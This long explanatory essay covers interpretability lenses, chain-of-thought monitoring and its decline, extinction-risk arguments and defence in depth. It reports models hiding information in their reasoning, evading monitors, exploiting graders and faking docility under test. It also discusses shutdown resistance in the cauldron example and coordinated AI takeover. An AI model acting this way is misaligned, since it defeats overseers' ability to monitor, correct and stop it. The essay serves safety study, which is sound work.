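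The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is more open-ended. It produces a list of words that a model's internal state makes it inclined to use, even if the model never uses them. The method has three steps:

1. Take the internal state at one layer of the network, which is a long list of numbers, and calculate how a small change in it would affect the final layer at the same point in the text and at later points.
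2. Average these effects over 1,000 varied prompts. This separates the model's general tendency to express a concept from the way it uses the concept in one particular text.
3. Apply the average to the internal state that needs explaining, and convert the result into a ranked list of words.

The average for layer ℓ is J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where h is the internal state, t is a position in the text, t′ is the same or a later position, and E is the average over positions and prompts.

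The lens works on commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can reveal that a model has detected a bug in code before the model writes anything about it. Gurnee and colleagues also applied it to two models deliberately trained to misbehave. It found the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it.

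These models had known faults, so the results do not show how often the lens would miss an unknown one. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it can only find concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its output for roughly the first third of the network is mostly noise. Anthropic adds in its summary that language models do most things without using the internal patterns the lens detects. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model still conversed normally but could no longer do more complex reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, since an elaborate plan would probably require such reasoning, but nobody has shown that every dangerous behaviour would.

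### Reasoning that models write down

Many leading models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each written step becomes input for the next, so a long calculation has to pass through words, which people or other AI models can check for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers invest in this monitoring, although they described it as fragile and expected it to miss some misbehaviour.

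Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that have to hold for it to work:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. The reasoning is in language that people can read.
3. It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour when the reasoning reveals it.
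5. Reading the reasoning catches more than watching the model's actions alone.

A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Writing may also give it room to compute something that the words don't describe. It could also hide information in its choice of words, which is a form of steganography. Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests because no single test detects all of these failures.

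In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by giving them hints about the answers to exam questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures may exaggerate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them, and other measures rated many of the same explanations as faithful.

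Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one OpenAI model checked records of another's behaviour. It missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. According to Exame, OpenAI did not give the number of records or explain the difference, and reading the reasoning helped monitors in other tests. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes cases that may help explain the difference. In one, a model's reasoning openly set out a plan to hide information from the user. In another, the reasoning presented the concealment as offering "a different perspective", and a monitor that accepted this description would have found nothing wrong.

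### What changed in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a reassuring result, since a model that can't control how it writes its reasoning probably can't disguise that reasoning either. But by September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain incriminating information.

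OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how well models can control their reasoning. The company gave models ordinary exam questions with an arbitrary rule for their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the rule was to think about anything except the question. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and it then answered correctly.

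Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but this doesn't show that it is inclined to disguise its reasoning, and it did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. The company therefore thinks that evasion may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without writing its reasoning down.

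Monitorability declined mostly because Astra's reasoning was often short and sometimes empty, which left monitors little to read. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, the gap between the models largely closed in several tests but remained in two. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, this was because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily, not because it was more transparent.

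How much protection remains depends on how much a model can do without written reasoning. Gould and Ward's *Think Fast* (2026) tested this with more than 30,000 questions. It measured how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That figure has doubled roughly every year for six years and passed three minutes with GPT-5.5. The paper's median forecasts, which are highly uncertain, were more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. But OpenAI's system card cites AISI tests suggesting that Astra may have increased this time about tenfold. If that estimate carries over to Gould and Ward's measure, Astra has already passed their forecast for 2030.

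Even when a model needs its written reasoning to complete a task, that reasoning may leave out something important. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such failures in models with up to 31 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards and the cause is unknown, but the finding weakens the case for trusting written reasoning just because the model needs it.

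A design choice may partly explain the decline. In an ordinary transformer, information passes through the layers once for each token, and longer reasoning has to go through written text. A looped transformer sends information through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* that OpenAI had used this method in part of Astra. According to studies he cites, looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so a company that keeps reasoning in words could give up a large saving in computing power. Critics worried mainly that competitors would copy the method and take it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might become harder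 for reasons unrelated to architecture.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he co-wrote two months later, found evidence for both explanations. Some changes in architecture improved models' ability to work without written reasoning, but so did making the underlying model better at predicting text. Training by reward and training on text from other models could both increase models' control over their reasoning. The study's measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they led OpenAI to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way. A company can avoid using looped transformers, but it can't easily make a model more capable without also making it better at predicting text.

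The trend extends beyond one company. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than past models, though still legible. In December, AISI concluded from its own testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Explaining a decision and ruling out a plan

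How much transparency people need depends on the risk. Someone refused a loan by a bank's model needs a faithful account of that one decision, including which facts led to the refusal and what would have changed the result. The explanation doesn't have to fit any other applicant. The bank can test it by raising the applicant's income in the data and rerunning the model. Rudin's advice works well for this kind of decision because a bank can often use a model simple enough to read.

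Ruling out hidden intent requires knowing that no part of the model would produce a harmful plan in any situation it might meet. Harmless examples can't prove this, however many there are, though a single harmful one would disprove it. The quotation-mark circuit comes from a small model built specifically to be understood, yet its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the model uses only nine of them to close quotations. Gao and colleagues explained those nine, but even a complete explanation of that task leaves the other 32 unexplained.

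The search also depends on what researchers expect to find. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two models that behaved in the same hostile way. Training led one to treat its hostility as harmful but worth hiding, and the other to treat it as a way of protecting users. Probes detected the first model's internal conflict but missed the second model, which had none. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends assuming, for now, that nobody can inspect or list all the goals a model has learned. It calls for more theoretical work before anyone relies on this assumption for future systems.

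Defenders of partial transparency reply that safety doesn't require a complete list. A dangerous plan may take many steps, and a monitor needs to catch only one of them. If it has a 50% chance of catching each suspicious step and the chances are independent, it has about a 97% chance of catching a plan with five such steps. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI believes that a monitor of its agents' written reasoning would probably have caught their attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running.

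This is a good reason to keep such monitoring, but the 97% depends heavily on the monitor's chance of catching each step being independent of the others. If a monitor misses the first step because the model's reasoning makes it sound innocent, it may miss the other four for the same reason. The value of detection also depends on what people can do afterwards. A bank that discovers an unfair refusal can reconsider the application, but a warning about a very capable system helps only if it arrives while people can still stop that system.

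Developers can also lose the evidence in a model's written reasoning by using it carelessly. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to omit them without changing its behaviour. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, yet the model's control over its reasoning increased during training.

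In the system card for Astra, OpenAI said it would not accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the new model's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Monitors that also saw the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

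## Why would a risk of human extinction be a different kind of problem?

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting early versions fail, finding out why, and building better ones. People who see extinction risk as a separate problem think this method will stop working once AI becomes capable enough. The best-known statement of this view is "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

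Yudkowsky is very pessimistic, but he sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful system that did something vital and had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think the problem is impossible. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, listing the simple methods that work, could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he doubts they will find those methods in time. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is their prediction for any superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques. *The Problem*, an introduction MIRI published the same year, says the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond forcefully.

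That figure is a judgement, and the argument behind it is easier to assess as five separate claims:

1. *No learning from the decisive failure.* If a failure kills everyone, nobody can correct the design afterwards.
2. *Search.* A capable system may look for ways round its safeguards, which a broken part does not do.
3. *Tests on weaker systems.* Developers test safeguards on systems too weak to take over, then rely on them for systems that could.
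4. *Shared means.* Many different goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. *Costs to everyone.* One developer's failure falls on people everywhere.

### A rocket, a space probe and an attacker

Yudkowsky explained the difficulty with three comparisons in a talk at Stanford, *AI Alignment* (2016). The first was with rockets, which are hard to build because extreme forces break parts that would hold up in ordinary machines. As *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?* summarises, a rapid gain in capability would similarly stress an AI system's design by introducing many new things that could change and go wrong. The comparison supports the claim about testing, because a training method that keeps a weak system honest may fail with a strong one, just as a valve that works on a workbench may fail in flight.

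His comparison with a space probe is about repair. Nobody can reach a probe after launch, so engineers design it to accept software updates. If a fault stops it from receiving them, the probe is lost. Retraining and shutdown are ways to correct an AI system, but they wouldn't work if the system had already found a way to block them. The comparison shows why a fault after launch can be impossible to fix, but it understates the danger of extinction, because engineers who lose a probe can build another. NASA has landed several craft on Mars since it lost the Mars Polar Lander.

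Suppose a computer program fails on one input in a billion. If inputs arrive at random, most users will never see the failure. But an attacker who finds that input can use it every time, so a secure program has to withstand the worst case as well as the usual one. Yudkowsky thinks a capable AI system with the wrong goal would look for flaws the way an attacker does.

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, disputes this comparison in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He argues that a security engineer has enemies from the start, whereas an AI developer faces one only if training has gone wrong, so the developer could succeed by never creating an enemy. This is a good reason to work on training, but it is less useful to someone designing safeguards, which are meant to limit the harm when training has gone wrong.

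### When there would be a "first critical try"

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from the "first critical try", the first time people run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. People can learn a great deal from weaker systems before then. If they had unlimited attempts at the dangerous stage as well, he thinks they would find out what works within about a hundred years.

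The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this idea in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* and found it hard to define. In one sense, people make critical tries all the time. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is relying on it not being poisoned, and will learn nothing if they are wrong. People don't usually worry about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. Having only one try makes a failure worse, but it doesn't make the failure likely.

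Carlsmith therefore ties the phrase to a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Until an AI system has this advantage, a takeover attempt would fail, so people are safe from one whatever the system's goals are. After that, they are safe only if the system does not try. People might not notice when a system gains the advantage, and they would face the same problem again with the next, more capable system.

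It isn't certain that any system will ever get such an advantage. Carlsmith separates four forms it could take:

| Form of advantage | What it means | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other agents. | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any one agent. |
| Coordination | A group of agents could take over by working together, and is able to do so. | Depend less on AI agents to restrain each other, and block the channels they could use to coordinate. |
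| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if enough agents each seized some within a short period, without any agreement. | This is harder to prevent, because blocking communication is not enough. |
| Long-term correlation | The same would happen even if the agents acted over a longer period. | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one. |

He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system could ever take over. The obvious way to do this is to have AI systems restrain one another. Defending against a superintelligent hacker might require a superintelligent security system, and restraining a military that uses AI might require an opponent that uses it too. But these systems could then have enough combined power to take over. They might still be unable to do so if they could not communicate without being monitored. Even then, a war or one system's visible rebellion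 could give many of them a reason to act at around the same time.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between having only one try and having no way to learn beforehand. The first astronauts to attempt a Moon landing succeeded. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed most of the mission and flown the lander to within about 16 kilometres of the surface. People often get a difficult thing right the first time if they can practise in conditions that are similar enough and less dangerous.

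By definition, nobody could learn from their own extinction, but this is a reason to expect extinction only if rehearsals for superintelligence would be too unlike the real thing. The Moon's gravity was the same during the rehearsal for the landing as during the landing itself. AI systems, however, might actively work against people's attempts to learn about their motives, which Carlsmith regards as a particularly important possible reason that rehearsals would be too different.

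### Why many goals would favour staying switched on

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals often call for the same early steps. In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky gave the example of two travelers, one going to Toronto and the other to Tokyo, who may both begin by taking a car to the airport. Similarly, a system that makes paperclips and a system that makes diamonds would both do better with more materials and computing power.

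His shutdown example is a robot that has to fill a cauldron. It scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes, and nothing else can go wrong. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 0.99, while disabling it gives 1. The robot also won't necessarily stop when the cauldron looks full, because continuing could raise its expected score by increasing the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

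Even if the robot also gets 1 point for stopping when somebody presses a button, it will probably have a reason to influence whether anyone does, because it is unlikely to expect exactly the same score in both cases. If stopping is easier than filling the cauldron, it may even try to provoke someone into pressing the button.

Another attempt adds a balancing bonus, θ, to the robot's score when the button is pressed:

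θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend]

Here U_normal is the score for filling the cauldron, U_suspend is the score for stopping, and each "max" is the best expected score the robot could get. The bonus makes up the difference, so the robot's expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The robot therefore plans as if nobody will ever press it. It has no reason to keep the button connected, and it might build other machines that nobody can switch off. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow shutdown without seeking it.

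This is a problem for agents that maximise a score, and it isn't obvious that today's models do. MIRI replies that the concern applies to any system that can complete long tasks in an unpredictable world. Such a system has to get round obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does when it changes its plan after an opponent blocks it. A person who wants to stop the system is also an obstacle, and so is retraining, since it could replace the system's goal.

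Even if this reasoning is right, it doesn't establish whether developers will create a system with a dangerous goal. Some writers argue that they will, based on the number of possible goals. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces this approach through nearly two decades of writing by Yudkowsky and others at MIRI. According to this argument, if describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and hardly any of them would want what people want.

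Gyges compares this with the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. That calculation assumes the whole protein appears at random in one step, but evolution usually modifies something that already works. For instance, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike. AI developers also start from earlier models and train new ones mainly on things people have written. The proportion of all possible minds that are dangerous is therefore very weak evidence about the next model a company will train.

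This is a convincing objection to arguments that treat training as a random draw, but it doesn't refute the reasoning about shutdown, which concerns what a system would do once it had a goal. Yudkowsky also argues from an actual case, human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to leave as many descendants as possible, yet they invented contraception. He takes this as evidence that training a mind for one thing can leave it wanting another, and that the difference may appear only when the mind becomes capable enough to have new options. But evolution is a single example, and it had no engineers checking the results along the way.

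According to Gyges, incremental development goes suddenly and badly wrong only if researchers greatly misjudge how big a step they have taken or how well they understand their existing systems. The second mistake is easy to imagine, because no one can see much of what happens inside current models.

### How a system could get round its safeguards

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers build a system to make people smile. At first it improves their lives. After an upgrade, it works out that heroin would produce more smiles, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. The system becomes more capable again and finds the best plan that the penalty doesn't cover, which is altering people's brains to produce large amounts of opiates. By now it can predict that the programmers would object, so it keeps its outward behaviour reassuring.

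The system's goal stays the same while the range of plans it can find grows. Each new rule blocks one plan, and the system then chooses the next best, which may be almost identical. A broken part, such as a burst pipe, does not search for a way around the repair.

Yudkowsky adds that people may be unable to say in advance how a more capable system would get past them. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but can predict that it will win. That prediction is reasonable because we have seen many chess games. The same argument is harder to assess when applied to safeguards, because someone can use it to predict that a safeguard will fail without identifying a flaw in it. An engineer can fairly ask what the flaw is, though failing to find one doesn't prove that the safeguard is sound.

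Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, regard deception by AI as an important engineering problem that developers should keep working on during and after development. They point out that defenders also have advantages, since they can examine the inside of the system, use other AI to look for deception, and add more defences outside the system. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention, because an attacker needs a forbidden answer only once but has to escape notice every time. His main example is a human misusing a model, though the same logic could apply to a misaligned agent.

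These advantages depend on the defenders being able to recognise a bad action. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, overseeing systems that are less capable than people should not be especially hard, because a person can read a transcript and judge whether the system did anything wrong. A person may not be able to judge a more capable system reliably. The claim about search therefore gets stronger as the gap in ability grows, but while the gap is small, several imperfect safeguards may still be enough.

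### Who bears the cost of a failure

Most product safety rules are designed for products that become dangerous only after release. A faulty brake line can't hurt the public while the car is in the factory, so a company can build the car, test it and then decide whether to sell it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that this sequence is inadequate for advanced AI, because a capable system might escape while its developers were still testing it. Software doesn't need to be intelligent to spread. In 1988, a program released from a computer at MIT infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet within 24 hours. Korzekwa also notes that people other than the developer would suffer almost all of the harm from a catastrophe.

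Competition makes the problem worse, because a careful developer can prevent only its own mistakes. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that about two years after one organisation became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so too. He thinks that limiting one's own system to safe tasks doesn't solve this, because it doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. He concludes that the first developer to succeed would have to use its system to stop everyone else, and that any system powerful enough to do this would itself be dangerous. This conclusion is among the most disputable parts of his argument, since it largely dismisses the possibility of governments agreeing on limits and enforcing them for long enough.

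Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about where the harm would fall. They compare accidents involving civilian AI with accidents at nuclear power stations, which mainly affect the surrounding area. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and local opposition held the nuclear power industry back in many places. The comparison works well for a hospital's triage tool or a company's coding agent, but it assumes that the damage stays near its source, which Korzekwa and Yudkowsky doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an AI agent might escape from a little-known organisation and copy itself, but they treat this as a misalignment problem, which they address separately.

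Barak accepts that a misaligned superintelligence might exist and argues that humanity could survive it. The damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present arsenal, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak thinks people could likewise withstand a hostile superintelligence if the AI systems used for defence were stronger than those used for attack. He agrees that a single superintelligence with no rivals could destroy humanity if it wanted to.

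Barak's argument shifts attention from the worst system to the balance between systems, a useful correction to stories about one all-powerful machine. The balance helps only if the defending systems are reliable. If developers trained them all by similar methods, they might share a hidden fault, and the defenders could become attackers too. This would be a common-cause failure on a very large scale, and it is the situation Carlsmith describes as a coordination advantage. Barak recognises that much depends on making sure the defending systems pursue the goals people gave them.

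### Would a dangerous system fail an earlier test?

Narayanan and Kapoor's separate answer on misalignment relies on staged adoption, which means giving a system more power only after it has done well in less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. A system with so little common sense would therefore never get enough power to turn the world into paperclips.

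This is a strong reply to the original paperclip story, in which a brilliant machine takes an order too literally. It also gives engineers a practical rule, since a company can refuse to expand a system's permissions until the system has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 before further measurements settled the question.

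Others think the technology is advancing gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of today's, so he thinks lessons from current models will remain useful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported in early 2026 that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argued that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He does not expect a model to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, because new models are expensive and improve fairly slowly during training. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

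Researchers also create problems on purpose to practise solving them. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other simple species that biologists study. A team might train a model to deceive people, then check whether a proposed safeguard detects it.

Gradual progress helps only if people have time to learn between steps. Barak himself is cautious about this. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly 100. He suggests that within about ten years, AI could make a change comparable to going from bicycles to spaceships.

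Staged adoption removes systems whose faults appear while they are weak, but the most important objection is that it would promote a system whose faults appear only once it is strong. Suppose a system has a goal its developers would reject, understands that they are testing it, and is still too weak to resist them. Its best plan is to behave well, passing tests and gaining permissions until it no longer needs to. MIRI makes this point by distinguishing a system that is docile from one that acts docile when it is convenient. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky adds that a system could hide how capable it is, so its developers might not know which stage they had reached.

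A system can pass tests in this way without planning to deceive anyone. Korzekwa cites an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria on small computer programs that copied themselves and evolved. Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rate began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying during the test.

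The test removed every fast copier except those that happened to be slow under test conditions, so those programs passed without any awareness of being tested. But the experiment also supports people who expect to learn from mistakes. Ofria discovered the problem because the programs visibly sped up in their normal environment, and he could still study them and change the test. The rejoinder is decisive only if the first visible sign of trouble comes too late to study the system and correct the problem.

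A comparison with steam power shows why a problem with an easy solution could still be dangerous. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle that reportedly had no brakes, and according to one story it ran into a wall. Pumps don't move, so decades of experience with them would not have taught anyone to fit brakes. Brakes are easy to invent after a crash, but people who worry about superintelligence fear that they may need an equally simple safeguard and discover this too late.

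Yudkowsky has tried to estimate how many problems would remain hidden. One problem that appears only once a system is capable enough is that it may behave well in order to deceive its programmers. He suggests that, if we know nothing else, we might guess that this problem comes about halfway through the list of those that superintelligence will raise. About half of the problems would then first appear after systems had become capable of this deception. He acknowledges that he is guessing from ignorance, and we can't infer from his guess how many of the later problems would be fatal.

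Yudkowsky doubts that model organisms could fill the gap, because researchers would have to predict all of the fatal problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on much more capable systems. But researchers could learn something useful without achieving all this. If a solution developed on one generation of models keeps working on the next few without changes, that is some evidence that it will carry over further. If solutions repeatedly fail to carry over, that would support Yudkowsky's view.

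Current results fit both sides' expectations. Leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, early enough for people to catch and study it, as the gradual view predicts. MIRI replies that the first systems to attempt deception are bad at it, which may lead people to underestimate the danger. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who favours improving safeguards step by step, told Transformer that this work is still happening "on easy mode" because the models aren't truly superhuman yet.

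### Which parts of the problem are new

Security engineers have long faced intelligent opponents, including employees who already have access to the system. A misaligned AI might be far more capable than any of them, but that is a difference of degree, at least until its overseers can no longer recognise an attack.

How far harm spreads to other people is also a matter of degree. Radioactive material from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe in 1986, and a virus that escaped from a laboratory could travel further. Extinction would be the most extreme case of a problem that governments already try to handle with international rules, inspections and liability.

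Nuclear engineers can't test every safeguard under the conditions in which it matters most, because they can't melt down a working reactor to see what happens. Instead, they test parts separately and calculate how the whole would behave. Yudkowsky compares a powerful AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its designers' precautions keep working. But a reactor's physics is the same whether or not an inspector is present. Some products have behaved differently under test. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected a test, but people at the company had written the software and knew what it did. An AI that learned to do this by itself, without its developers knowing and as part of a wider plan, would be new.

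A machine with reasons to resist shutdown would also be new to engineering. A reactor, for example, gains nothing by staying on. Companies and governments often resist attempts to close them down, but they are made up of people, who need food and can change sides. The cauldron example shows that an incentive to resist shutdown follows from a very simple way of choosing actions. It doesn't show how strongly that incentive would affect a system trained in some other way.

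The finality of extinction has no real precedent, though nuclear war is the closest. People have so far avoided a full-scale nuclear war, partly by learning from accidents and near misses. They could do the same with AI if dangerous systems produced warnings that people could recognise and survive. That depends mainly on whether good behaviour in weaker systems is reliable evidence about stronger ones. If it is, developers can approach the dangerous stage in steps, much as NASA approached the Moon. If systems behave well only because they are weak, even a long record of safe operation would not show whether stronger systems would be safe.

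## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one?

If engineers can't make one safeguard reliable enough, they usually add more, so that harm occurs only when all of them fail at once, an approach called defence in depth. The psychologist James Reason pictured the safeguards as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where a hazard gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind relies on it against misuse.

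### Multiplying the odds

Suppose an AI agent sometimes attempts a harmful action, by mistake or otherwise. Three safeguards check every attempt, each misses 1 in 100, and any one of them can stop an attempt. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss, the chance that all three miss is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million.

Real safeguards often share some causes of failure. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. The nuclear industry pioneered the study of such failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study.

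The simplest method is the beta-factor model, in which β (beta) is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a common cause. As the software company PTC explains in its manual page *Beta Factor Model*, the model assumes that every safeguard in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs. If β is 5%, the calculation for the three safeguards has four steps:

1. Divide each safeguard's miss rate of 0.01 into 0.0005 from the common cause and 0.0095 from causes of its own.
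2. Work out how often all three miss for separate reasons. This is 0.0095³, or slightly less than 1 in a million.
3. Add the common cause, which defeats all three at a rate of 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.
4. The total is about 0.000501, roughly 500 times the rate for independent safeguards.

The difference matters most over many attempts. If p is the chance that all the safeguards miss one attempt, the chance of at least one breach in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 10,000 attempts, this is about 1% for the independent safeguards and over 99% for those with the common cause. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that nobody changes anything after a failed one.

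A fourth safeguard of the same kind would cut the rate at which all the safeguards fail independently to 1 in 100 million. But the rate at which a common cause defeats them all would stay at about 5 in 10,000, because it would defeat the fourth safeguard too. Reducing β would help more, though it would have to fall a long way. With three safeguards, the common cause remains the main danger until it accounts for fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of each safeguard's failures.

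The 5% is only an illustration, and how much common causes weaken a set of safeguards depends on the system. *The Beta Factor Method*, by another software company, ReliaSoft, gives the example of two computer disks that back each other up. The pair has a 0.0016 chance of failing within a year, about five times the 0.0003 calculated by ignoring common causes. The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats every safeguard, while a real one may defeat two and spare the third.

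### Programs that failed together

Leveson, who later developed the STAMP accident model, and John Knight ran the classic test of independence on N-version programming. In this method, several people write separate programs for the same job, and the system accepts the answer that most of the programs give. Its supporters assumed that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes.

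Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

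The programs were individually very reliable. Of the 27, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 cases, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. In the preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a single university's teaching doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would lead people to make the same mistakes independently.

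Safeguards with no parts in common can still fail together if the same attempts are hard for all of them to recognise. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 is hard to recognise, and each of three safeguards misses half of these hard attempts and about 0.5% of the rest. Each safeguard still misses about 1 attempt in 100 overall. But all three miss 1 in 8 of the hard attempts, so together they let through about 1 attempt in 800. That is more than 1,000 times the rate of 1 in a million that multiplying their overall miss rates would give.

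Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond this one small application. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment refuted the usual calculation of how much redundancy helps, but it did not show that redundancy is useless. No more than eight programs ever failed together, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right in all one million cases.

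Snover uses a comparison with hard disks to argue that engineers can build safe systems from unreliable parts. The comparison is limited because disks in different cities mostly wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design faults need not appear independently, because wear is physical and a design fault is present from the start. Two copies of the same AI monitor would have the same design faults.

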